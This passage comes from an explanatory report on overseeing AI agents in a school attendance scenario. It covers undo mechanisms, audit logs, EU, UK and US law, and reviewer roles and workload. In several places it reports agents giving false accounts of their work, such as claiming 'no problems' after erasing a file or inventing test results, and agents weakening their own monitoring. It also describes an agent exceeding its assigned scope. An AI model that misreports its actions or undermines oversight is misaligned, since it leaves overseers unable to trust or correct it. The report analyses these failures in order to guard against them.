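To shorten the second delay, the supplier needs the name and telephone number of a person at the school, because a warning sent to the office mailbox would land among the messages the agent itself reads and sorts. The supplier should also send the warning before it knows exactly what happened. The school can withdraw the agent's access within minutes of a two-line message, and the explanation can follow.

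### Undo depends on the kind of action

Once the agent has stopped, the officer can start on repairs, but these often fail. Among the file-damage reports with a known outcome, 40% involved a partial or total loss that the user could not recover. Success depends largely on what the agent changed and what the software had saved beforehand.

| What the agent did | How to reverse it | What may remain |
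|---|---|---|
| Edited or deleted a shared document | Restore an earlier version from its history | Colleagues' later edits may need to go back in by hand |
| Changed many database records | Restore the old values, or the whole database from a snapshot | Decisions people made while the records were wrong |
| Booked a meeting | Cancel it and tell the guests | Guests have already seen the invitation |
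| Put a message in a delayed queue | Delete it before it leaves | Nothing |
| Sent a message that someone has read | Send a correction or telephone | What the reader now knows or has done |

A snapshot is a copy of a whole database at one moment. Restoring one is the right remedy if an agent has wiped a table, but it is poorly suited to correcting the morning's 36 absence reasons. Returning the attendance system to its state at 9:18 would remove the girl's false entry, but also every register that teachers had submitted since. Reversing only the agent's own changes avoids this. The software should first check that each entry still has the value the agent gave it, or it may overwrite a correction that a colleague has already made.

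Some actions have no saved state to restore, so they need an opposite action instead. *POLAR* (2026) describes several systems that record or prepare these opposite actions and run them in reverse order after a failure. To cancel a meeting, the software would withdraw the invitation and then delete the booking. *POLAR* criticizes this approach because people can check the recovery steps only after they have run. That matters at the school because withdrawing an invitation sends the family another email, which the officer may want to word personally.

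Messages are easiest to cancel before they go out. If the software holds each absence notice for five minutes, the officer can check the list at 9:26 and delete the one to Mark Reed, the father barred by a court. Unlike a message awaiting approval, a delayed message goes out if nobody acts, so the delay offers no protection when the officer is away from the screen. It therefore suits routine notices, for which a five-minute wait does little harm but a longer one would be dangerous if a child were missing.

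After someone has read a message, the school can only limit the consequences. The school should send a correction to everyone who received the original, stating the mistake plainly and asking them to undo anything they did because of the message. If a parent is already out looking for a child who is in class, the school should phone the parent.

Emailing Mark Reed to explain that the school should not have told him about Daniel's absence could make things worse, because it would confirm that the information was accurate and important. A message to Daniel's mother would be more useful, because she can take precautions. A person should decide what to say in both cases, because the agent could repeat the disclosure in its next message.

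### Holding changes back until a person accepts them

Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that software should make undo standard for every agent. The agent would act first, a person would check the result, and the software would reverse it if necessary. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code or command beforehand. If a service has no undo, the software can sometimes create one, for example by saving a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. It can also group steps so that if one fails, it undoes them all.

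When an action can't be reversed, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues instead limit the possible damage in advance. A user might let an agent read mail but not send it, or let it order a pizza, accepting that it may go to the wrong address, but not give it access to a bank account.

The argument that an agent's action is easier to judge afterwards fits a deleted folder better than a false attendance record. A missing folder is obvious, but "family has informed the school" is no easier to judge after the agent has entered it than before. Checking afterwards also requires someone to look before the harm spreads.

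YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built after studying the 290 reports, avoids part of this problem by storing the agent's edits, deletions and renamings separately from the real files. The agent works on what looks like the user's computer. At the end, the user receives a list of the combined changes and accepts or discards them; the agent can't accept its own changes.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command changed. If the agent finds unexpected damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another method. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a protected file and denies access if the user does not answer.

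The researchers tested this with 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. One command was supposed to tidy the layout of some code but also deleted documentation. On its own, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the original files were still intact and a user could have rejected the changes at the end.

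On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%). It needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, so the protection did not come from asking more questions.

The 11 projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, which made unexpected changes easier to notice. A program played the user, so the tests don't show how many people would have rejected the last three changes. In those three cases, which are the most like the girl's record, the damage looked like a normal part of the job, such as a setup script replacing the user's settings. A hurried reviewer might well have accepted it too.

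YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer. Other designs apply the same idea to messages and online services. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds irreversible actions until a group of related steps is complete. If the task fails, the software cancels the actions it is still holding and reverses the others where possible. This works only for actions that someone has labelled correctly. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks the combined effect of all the steps before releasing anything, which might catch a confidential note being copied into a letter.

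The school could use this approach for the three meeting invitations, since sending them at the end of the morning would harm nobody. The absence notices can't wait for the whole task to finish at 10:38. For the record changes, the agent could put its 36 reasons in a draft register until the officer accepts them, but teachers would see those absences as unexplained in the meantime.

### What the log should record

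All these repairs depend on a log that connects each change to the instruction and evidence behind it. For the girl whose mother did not know whether she was coming in, a useful entry would look like this:

| Question | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Who instructed the agent? | Attendance officer, instruction dated 3 September; daily schedule started the run |
| What did the agent propose? | Set the reason for absence to "family has informed the school" |
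| What was the evidence? | Mother's message of 8:47, with a link to the full text |
| Who approved it? | Nobody; a standing rule allows record changes |
| What ran? | One call to the attendance system at 9:21, accepted |
| What changed? | Reason for absence, from blank to "family has informed the school" |
| What happened later? | Officer corrected the entry at 17:02 |

The proposal and the action need separate lines because they can differ, for instance when the officer edits a letter before approving it or the mail service rejects an address. Writing "Nobody" under approval is better than leaving it blank, because a blank could mean the software failed to record a name. Recording the old value lets a person make the correction without searching through backups.

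The log should include refusals, failed attempts and changes to the agent's permissions. YoloFS logs blocked attempts and new rules alongside file changes, and it never edits or deletes existing entries. When an agent returns to an earlier snapshot, the steps it abandoned stay in the log, so a user can still find out what went wrong.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. The school's agent should therefore have no permission to edit its log or switch off its alerts. The officer can also compare the agent's log with the mail service's own list of sent messages. If the log contains 21 messages and the sent folder contains 23, two messages went out by a route that the log does not cover.

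### Why the agent's own summary is not evidence

A person who asks an agent what happened may get a wrong answer, even though asking seems like the quickest way to find out. The agent generates its answer as new text, and nothing guarantees that the text matches what the software did. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

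In reports that described the agent's reaction to the damage, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Another 11% gave false accounts, including invented test results and recovery steps. These figures cover only cases where something had gone wrong, but that is when the school most needs an accurate account.

A summary can also mislead when nothing in it is made up. In one of the YoloFS tests, a script had overwritten the user's settings, and the model misjudged the change and so described the new settings as "safe and expected". The attendance agent's summary would have the same flaw. "Families have explained 36 absences" gives the correct number of entries, but one of them is the girl's. To find the error, the officer has to open her entry and read what her mother wrote.

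## What do laws and school contracts require?

A school that keeps such a log can also use it to show that it has met its legal duties. Those duties depend on the country, the product and the kind of decision. The legal texts use several phrases instead of "human direction". The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of some systems. Under UK data law, the rules for a decision depend on whether it had "meaningful human involvement". US student-privacy rules consider whether a school has "direct control" over how a supplier uses the school's records.

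The differences are easiest to see in two cases. In one, the attendance agent sends a family a routine absence note. In the other, a teacher's agent regrades a pupil's essay from B to C.

### A standard for US schools

In September 2026, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City affiliate announced that Microsoft had accepted binding terms for AI in schools. The contract is the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) from the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body that the unions founded with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic signed in November, and its agreement with the Academy (2026) has the same version number and key definitions as Microsoft's.

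Principle 4 of Microsoft's agreement, on human oversight, bars a covered AI system from making decisions for a school's educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". This is the agreement's closest equivalent to "human direction", a phrase it does not use.

This wording may give a school less human review than it expects. "Allowing for" means that a person must be able to review a decision, but a supplier could argue that nobody has to. The word "or" lets the review happen after the decision has taken effect. The agreement also doesn't define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether approving 30 grades with one click would count.

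The contract requires only an opportunity for human review, but summaries of it describe review as mandatory. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says that "high-risk decisions require human review". *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) says that companies cannot let AI make decisions without a human reviewing them. Unlike the fact sheet, the contract is not limited to high-risk decisions.

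If the agent lowers the essay grade and the teacher can see and reverse the change, the supplier has probably complied with that sentence, even if the teacher never looks. The Academy also promises to teach educators that they may not use AI for grading without human review, or for automated decisions about discipline or placement. This promise applies only to what the Academy teaches and does not restrict the software.

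Principle 4 does more to help a supervisor understand the product. It requires the supplier to publish a plain-language account of how the product works, including its known limits and the ways it can fail, and to describe the available oversight mechanisms.

The union says the agreement with Anthropic keeps educators in charge of instructional and other consequential decisions, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026).

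### Duties for action-taking features

An absence note is hardly a decision, so the clauses on agents matter more for it. Both agreements define an "agentic or action-taking feature" as one that can "initiate, approve, transmit, modify, or execute actions" for a user. They exclude features that only generate information, such as a chatbot that only drafts the message. The attendance agent fits the definition whenever it sends a message or changes a record. Because the definition includes "approve", an automatic reviewer that allows another agent's actions seems to fit too.

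Microsoft's agreement attaches several duties to these features, and some of them protect only student users:

| Where | Duty | Does it cover an agent that acts for staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 4 | Schools must be able to disable action-taking features for students | No |
| Principle 4 | Features that act for students outside the supplier's own systems, with significant effects, stay off until an administrator enables them | No |
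| Principle 4 | AI systems must not act beyond their defined scope, permissions or authorised limits | Yes |
| Principle 4 | "Any such capability" needs the school's approval, scoped permissions, appropriate human oversight and complete audit logging | Unclear |
| Principle 2 | The supplier assesses privacy before it activates new agentic powers that are likely to increase risk to students | Yes |
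| Principle 9 | The supplier gives notice of new agentic actions, and administrators can switch them on or off | Yes |
| Addendum B | The supplier keeps logs of access to student and staff data for at least 180 days, and ordinary users cannot alter them | Yes |

The unclear clause would be the most useful to the attendance officer because it combines approval, limits, oversight and a log. But it comes at the end of a paragraph that begins by discussing student users, so "any such capability" could mean every action-taking feature or only those that students use. A district could make the clause cover staff features by adding "including features that act for staff" to its own contract.

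The clause on scope does cover staff, and it comes close to banning the agent from going beyond its assigned tasks. If the school's settings and contract limit the agent to asking families about absences, and it answers a complaint instead, the school can argue that the product exceeded its defined scope, even though it had permission to send mail. Without a written limit, the school would have a much weaker case.

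The minimum period for keeping logs is short for a school. The record of a change made on 3 September could disappear in early March, but the officer may still need it in June if a parent disputes an absence. The school should therefore keep its own copy for longer.

### Ordinary mail and calendars may fall outside

These duties apply only to "AI Provider Educational Products", which are generative AI services designed and marketed mainly for students, educators and administrators. Both agreements exclude general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search and workplace assistance, even when a school buys and uses them.

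Whether the standard covers a product depends on how the company designed and sold it, even when the consequences for a pupil are serious. The attendance agent works in ordinary mail and calendars. If it is a general office agent that the school connected to those accounts, the standard probably doesn't cover the absence note. It probably also wouldn't cover the same agent changing the essay grade through the teacher's browser.

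It is not always clear which products the standard covers. Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's service for US school staff, includes the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Cowork, according to Education Week (2026). A teacher could reasonably think that the standard covers the whole package, while Anthropic could argue that it excludes Cowork because Cowork is a workplace assistant. Microsoft's agreement is similarly ambiguous because it lists security certificates for Microsoft 365, the company's office suite, although much of that suite looks like the kind of product the definition excludes.

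The standard also applies only to suppliers that have signed it. A small company that sells attendance software and hasn't signed has no duties under the standard, even if its product fits the definition. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI was discussing similar terms with the AFT, while Google, which dominates education technology in US schools, had not said whether it would offer them.

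Anthropic's separate *Usage Policy* (2026), in its November version, also covers its general-purpose products. It includes requirements for high-risk uses and guidelines for agents and products serving minors. But the policy mainly governs what users do, and Anthropic can suspend those who violate it. A school needs promises from the supplier, so it should ask for written confirmation that the standard covers the exact product it uses. If the standard doesn't cover that product, the district can still ask for the same terms in its own contract.

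### Who can enforce the standard?

In AFT's announcement of the Microsoft deal, union president Randi Weingarten called the deal "iron-clad" and said it had "real teeth". How much force it has in a district depends on that district's contract.

Accounts differ on when the terms apply. Gioino reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said they would take effect in every district on 1 November, even if a district did nothing. Microsoft's fact sheet states only that districts can add the terms from that date. The signed agreement lets a district enforce them once they are in its contract.

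*Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the terms apply to Anthropic's existing district agreements from 10 November. The AFT describes this as automatic, but the signed text applies the principles to customers who have "opted in". Both can be true if Anthropic adds the terms to its district contracts itself, but a district should check that its contract contains them.

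A district whose contract includes these terms can end the contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. The district can also seek damages or any other remedy that the contract or the law allows. If a public district uses Anthropic's school terms, an arbitrator may decide the dispute instead of a court, because Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) removes the arbitration clause only where state law prohibits it.

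The Academy's powers are more limited than "iron-clad" suggests. It can expel Microsoft from the standard and announce this publicly, but it must first allow a reasonable time for repairs. It cannot expel Microsoft for unfinished repairs while the company is working on them diligently. If the two sides disagree, senior representatives must consult before any expulsion. Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. If it is expelled, the terms already in a district's contract still apply. In an emergency, the Academy, the union or a district can go to court for an immediate order.

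Microsoft also agrees to defend the Academy and the AFT if a school or user sues them over a Microsoft educational product, and to pay any damages. The standard does not include a similar promise to districts.

In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Fairplay, a US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, praises the deal's limits on data use but argues that schools are in no position to enforce the contract. It wants laws that state attorneys general and private individuals can enforce, and it fears that the deal will persuade legislators that they don't need to act. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, most districts buy AI through ordinary purchasing procedures that rarely require a structured review of how a system performs or what risks it carries. A district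 that never tested an agent may not notice when its supplier breaks the terms.

Critics also object to the unions' position. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic funded the Academy with $23 million over five years. The Academy therefore has to police companies that pay for its work. *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), from the far-left World Socialist Web Site, treats this as collusion.

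The funding is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the terms are meaningless. They ban training AI models on student data, apart from a narrow safety exception, which is a significant concession from companies that build such models. The conflict matters most after a breach, when the Academy would have to decide whether to expel one of its own funders. A district can avoid relying on that decision by putting the terms in its contract and enforcing them itself.

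### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU has legislated instead of leaving these duties to contracts. The AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and a list in its Annex III includes four uses in education:

| High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|
| Deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one | Ranking applicants for a selective school |
| Evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a person's learning | Marking an essay |
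| Assessing the level of education a person should receive or can access | Recommending which pupils may take an advanced course |
| Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests | Flagging possible cheating from exam video |

Sending a routine absence note is not on the list. But if a parent replies and the agent answers, Article 50 may apply. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

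An agent that reassesses an essay and changes the grade is evaluating learning outcomes, so a provider that sells it for this purpose has a high-risk system unless an exemption applies. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As appropriate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act specifically mentions.

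Under Article 26, the school, as the organisation using the system, would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A teacher who can see the agent's grades but has no authority to change them would not meet this requirement. The school would also have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell pupils that it uses the system in decisions about them.

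These two articles do not apply yet. In 2026, the EU amended the Act and moved their start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A school that buys a grading agent now should ask how the provider will comply, because the agent may still be in use when the duties begin.

A school can also take on the provider's duties by accident. Suppose a company sells a general office agent that it doesn't intend for grading, and a school sets it up to mark essays. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The school could then be responsible for technical documentation and risk management that it can't realistically produce. Using a general-purpose agent to change grades could therefore put the heaviest burden on a school in the EU, even though the US standard may not cover that use.

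### Human review does not remove the high-risk label

Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of systems because they are high-risk. Contrary to a common claim, having a person review a system's output is not enough to remove that label. If it were, any system that complied with Article 14 would no longer need to comply with it.

There is an exemption, in Article 6(3), for systems on the list that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In particular, the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of the following:

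- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the person's assessment unless there is proper human review
- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment

Only the third item mentions human review. The Act's example is a system that compares grades a teacher has already given with that teacher's usual pattern and flags possible inconsistencies. The teacher therefore makes the first judgement.

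The essay case depends largely on who decides the grade. If the teacher has written "C" on the essay and the agent copies it into the gradebook, the agent is probably doing a narrow procedural task. If the agent reads the essay and proposes a C for the teacher to approve, it influences the outcome, even though the teacher approves the grade. Reviewers tend to approve what they are shown, which is a good reason for the law to treat a proposal this way.

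The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or performance. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. A school can ask to see those reasons, and "a teacher checks every grade" would not be sufficient.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

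The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, safeguards must protect the person. In the contract and consent cases, these include the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

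Article 22 is unlikely to cover a routine absence note, because telling a family that a child is absent doesn't decide anything significant about the child. But the rest of the GDPR still applies, so the school has to keep the information accurate and secure. If the agent tells Mark Reed, despite the court order, that his son is absent, the school has probably had a personal data breach. It would normally have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, and it would also have to tell the family if the risk to them is high.

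A grade for one essay probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 either, but a final grade that determines whether a pupil gets a university place very likely is. If the agent decides that final grade, the school has to work out whether the teacher's involvement means the decision is no longer *solely* automated.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score that predicts whether someone will repay a loan is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A woman who had been refused credit asked SCHUFA, the German credit agency that calculated her score, to explain it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. Had the court agreed, neither company would have had to give her the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and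 the lender couldn't explain the score.

By the same reasoning, the agent's proposed grade might itself be the automated decision if the teacher almost always accepts it. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, while the agent and the teacher work for the same school. But a school would still take a risk by relying on the teacher's name in the approval log. Guidance from European data-protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, so a teacher grading an essay should read it.

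### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

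The UK is more permissive than the EU about significant automated decisions. In most cases, an organisation may make them if it has a lawful basis for using the data. It must also tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses particularly sensitive data, such as health information.

Under this rule, a UK school could therefore let an agent set an important grade without a teacher's meaningful involvement, if the school gave the pupil those safeguards. Exam rules or the school's own policy might still forbid it. If a teacher reads the essay and decides the grade with the agent's help, the teacher is meaningfully involved and these particular safeguards don't apply. As in the EU, sending the routine absence note is not a significant decision.

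Timing also matters under the UK test because of the words "in the taking of the decision". A teacher who reviews a grade change only after a complaint wasn't involved in taking the decision, so it was still automated, though the review may provide the human intervention that the safeguards require. A supplier may be able to meet the US standard by allowing review after the agent has changed the grade.

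### US law on student records

The main US law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), has no equivalent rule on automated decisions. It covers schools that receive money from the Department of Education and restricts how they disclose personal information from education records, which include attendance and grades. Schools need written consent to disclose this information from a parent, or from a student who is 18 or older, unless an exception applies.

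An agent can disclose a record before it sends anyone a message, because the information it reads in the attendance system usually passes to the company that runs the model. Schools commonly rely on an exception that treats such a supplier as a "school official". The supplier must do work that the school would otherwise give to its own staff, and the school must have direct control over how the supplier uses and maintains the records. The supplier may use the information only for that work and generally may not pass it on.

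"Direct control" here concerns how the supplier handles records. A contract that limits what the supplier may do with attendance data can establish such control even if nobody reviews the agent's messages. A school must also use reasonable methods to restrict officials to the records they have a legitimate educational reason to see. Giving an attendance agent access to every welfare note would be hard to justify under that rule.

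Confusion over this exception has already affected teachers. Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in July and promised to align its data protections with FERPA. In August, it clarified that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might still break the law, according to Sparks. In Cognitive Resonance's *Why is Claude for Teachers?*, the education writer Benjamin Riley objects that the product leaves teachers to anonymise their students' data, although FERPA places its duties on districts and other institutions. Riley wrote before Anthropic signed the standard, but a teacher who connects an agent to school accounts without approval could still face the problem, because the district may have no contract that gives it direct control over the records.

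FERPA normally allows a school to send a parent a routine absence note about their own child, and an agent may send it if the supplier meets the conditions of the exception. Both separated parents usually have rights to the record. A school may treat a parent differently if it has evidence of a court order, state law or other binding document that specifically removes those rights. If the order barring Mark Reed removes his, a message to him would need some other legal basis, and it would be no defence that the message contained no visible error.

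FERPA doesn't prohibit an agent from changing a grade. It lets a parent ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, and request a hearing if the school refuses. This helps if the agent entered a C when the teacher had decided on a B. FERPA generally doesn't let a parent challenge the judgement behind a grade, so if the agent marked a pupil's essay harshly but recorded the grade correctly, the pupil may have no remedy under FERPA. State laws and district policies may add protections.

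Families cannot enforce FERPA's disclosure rules in court either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that the rules give individuals no right to sue. Families have to complain to the Department of Education instead. The department can ultimately withdraw a school's federal funding, but that penalty is too severe for one misdirected absence note. The union standard gives a district a contract claim against its supplier, but it doesn't clearly give the pupil's family one.

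## Who in an organisation should answer for an agent?

A family that cannot sue over a misdirected message will still ask the school who was responsible. If the attendance agent emailed Mark Reed about his son, the log may list the attendance officer as the approver. But others chose the agent, connected it to the contact list, and decided that one officer could check 21 messages while answering the telephone.

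### Separating the jobs

"A human in the loop" can mean at least five jobs, and a policy that names only one person may leave some of them undone.

| Job | What this person decides | What they need | At the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | What the agent is for, its limits, and when to change them | Knowledge of the work and of how the agent fails | Deputy head |
| Administrator | Which accounts and tools the agent can use | Control of its permissions | IT manager |
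| Reviewer | Whether a particular action goes ahead | Evidence, time and freedom to refuse | Attendance officer |
| Incident handler | When to stop the agent, whom to tell and what to repair | Authority to act at once | Safeguarding lead |
| Executive | Whether to accept the remaining risk and pay for supervision | Accurate figures and a budget | Head teacher |

IMDA describes a similar division of responsibility at PwC Singapore, a professional services firm whose agents draft sections of internal reports. The specialists who use a draft check its accuracy, while the project's owner is accountable for making sure a proper check is in place. A technical team handles changes to the underlying model. If a wrong figure gets through, the firm can ask whether the specialist checked carefully and whether the owner gave the specialist a fair chance to find it.

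A small school can combine some of these jobs. The owner can also be the reviewer, because approving messages every morning is a good way to find problems with the agent's limits. The administrator can also handle incidents, since stopping an agent mostly means cutting off its access.

Other combinations of roles remove a safeguard. If reviewers can change permissions, they can clear a long queue most quickly by allowing everything in it. If the owner also accepts the risk, the person who most wants the agent decides whether it is safe enough. After an incident, neither the person who approved the action nor the person who set the limits should lead the inquiry. A small school therefore needs at least three people: one to own the agent and review its actions, one to administer it and handle incidents, and a head teacher to accept the risk.

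The person handling an incident needs the authority to act before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not end the run for another two and a half hours. A reviewer may have good reasons to wait, but should not have to wait because they lack the authority to stop the run.

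The same paper proposes that AI companies list the decisions they will never leave to an agent, such as starting a large training run. A head teacher could write a similar list, which might include excluding a pupil or widening the agent's own access.

People also go on leave and change jobs. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* asks departments to name a delegate for absences and to have a way to pause an agent when nobody clearly owns it. When an owner leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate their agents unless someone else has explicitly taken them over. Without this rule, the attendance agent could start work in September on instructions from a deputy head who left in July.

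### How the nearest person gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame for something they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained the cooling water. No instrument showed the reactor's water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that began the accident. Journalists nevertheless focused on "human error", by which they generally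 meant the operators' errors.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and was starting to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

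Elish acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes in both accidents. She chose the cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. She also studied public blame rather than legal liability.

Operators don't always get the blame for an accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Elish concludes that operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is public from the start, when they could see that something was wrong, or when the equipment worked as its designers intended.

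By this reasoning, the attendance officer is more exposed to blame for the email to Mark Reed than for the false entry in the girl's attendance record. The email causes immediate alarm, the software has worked as designed, and the officer clicked "send", whereas nobody asked the officer to approve the false entry. If the approval screen leaves out the court order, requiring approval exposes the officer to more blame without giving them any real control.

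### Authority and the right to refuse

The officer can fairly answer for an approval only if they were free to refuse it, which means they could hold the message without first asking a manager. The school also needs a fallback for held messages, such as a telephone list, or the officer will feel pressure to approve them.

The officer should also be able to refuse to review, by saying "I can't check these properly today". Jason Bloomberg, an industry analyst, compares this to *jidoka*, the manufacturing principle that any worker who spots a defect may stop the production line. In the SiliconANGLE opinion piece *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026), Bloomberg says people should be able to do this without fear of blame, but doubts that such measures are enough when a business wants its agents to work faster. A school can check whether staff are really free to refuse by asking when someone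 last did so and what happened to them afterwards.

Bloomberg also describes "accountability laundering", in which responsibility is so unclear that everyone can deny it. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, one person takes too much of the blame. An organisation can help to prevent both by writing down, before any incident, who does each job.

### Is there enough time to review?

Digital NSW tells public servants in New South Wales that their role will shift from completing tasks to managing agents that do some of them. An employer that makes this change without adjusting the timetable has simply given someone a second job. A short calculation shows whether that job is possible:

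**time needed = requests per day × minutes per request**

The organisation then compares the result with the time the reviewer can spend reviewing without interruption. In the examples below, a proper check takes one minute.

| | School, ordinary day | School, flu outbreak | District office for 30 schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 21 | 63 | 630 |
| Time needed | 21 minutes | 63 minutes | 10.5 hours |
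| Uninterrupted time available | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Time per request if one person answers them all | 86 seconds | 29 seconds | 11 seconds |

On an ordinary day, the school's arrangement can work if a colleague takes the officer's calls for half an hour. But eighteen requests arrive at 9:26, and at a minute each the last family waits until 9:44, so the officer should start with the children most at risk. During a flu outbreak, the arrangement fails unless a second person helps. The school should therefore plan for its worst likely morning as well as its average one.

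At the district office, approval can only be nominal. The clerk would have 11 seconds per request. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically took 16 seconds and approved 55% of unsafe requests. The clerk also probably wouldn't know any of the families. To give each request a full minute, the district would need six clerks with two free hours each. It could also return the work to the schools or use standing rules to reduce the number of requests. If it does none of these, the executive should record that the messages go out without meaningful review, so that the clerk doesn't take the blame for missing an error.

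The largest users of agents face the same problem. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. If each record took ten minutes, reading them all would take more than 550 people reading for 30 hours a week. Anthropic uses software to filter and summarise the flagged records first, so its staff see only a small selection of them.

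A surge of flags can overwhelm a review team that normally keeps up. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff read 50 a week, clearing them would take about two years. They accept that staff could work faster in an emergency, but doubt this would be enough in a severe incident.

Canada's guide asks departments to decide, before they use an agent, who will oversee it. Their plans should also estimate how much oversight it will need and say how departments will deal with reviewers' fatigue as the use of agents grows.

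### Testing reviewers with planted requests

A reviewer with enough time may still miss errors. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Both figures are easy to collect, but neither measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. To measure that, the organisation also has to plant errors and count how many the reviewers find.

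Airports have used this method for years. Security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage hardly ever see a real bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore insert stored images of weapons into the scans of real bags. Officers then see threats more often and get regular feedback, and the airport can measure how many each officer finds. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

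*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. These rates are far above the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, but airport officers are trained and certified for a single task and know that tests will come. The comparison suggests that people can stay alert for rare dangers under the right conditions, though it doesn't show that planted errors alone would make an office worker as alert.

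The airport figure is probably also too high. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic because the weapon looked badly placed or because no attacker would hide it there. Weapons on loose items in a tray looked unrealistic more often (65%) than weapons inside bags (8%). Officers may learn to spot the fake image instead of the threat. But officers who find more inserted threats also do better in certification tests, so the scores are still useful for comparing officers.

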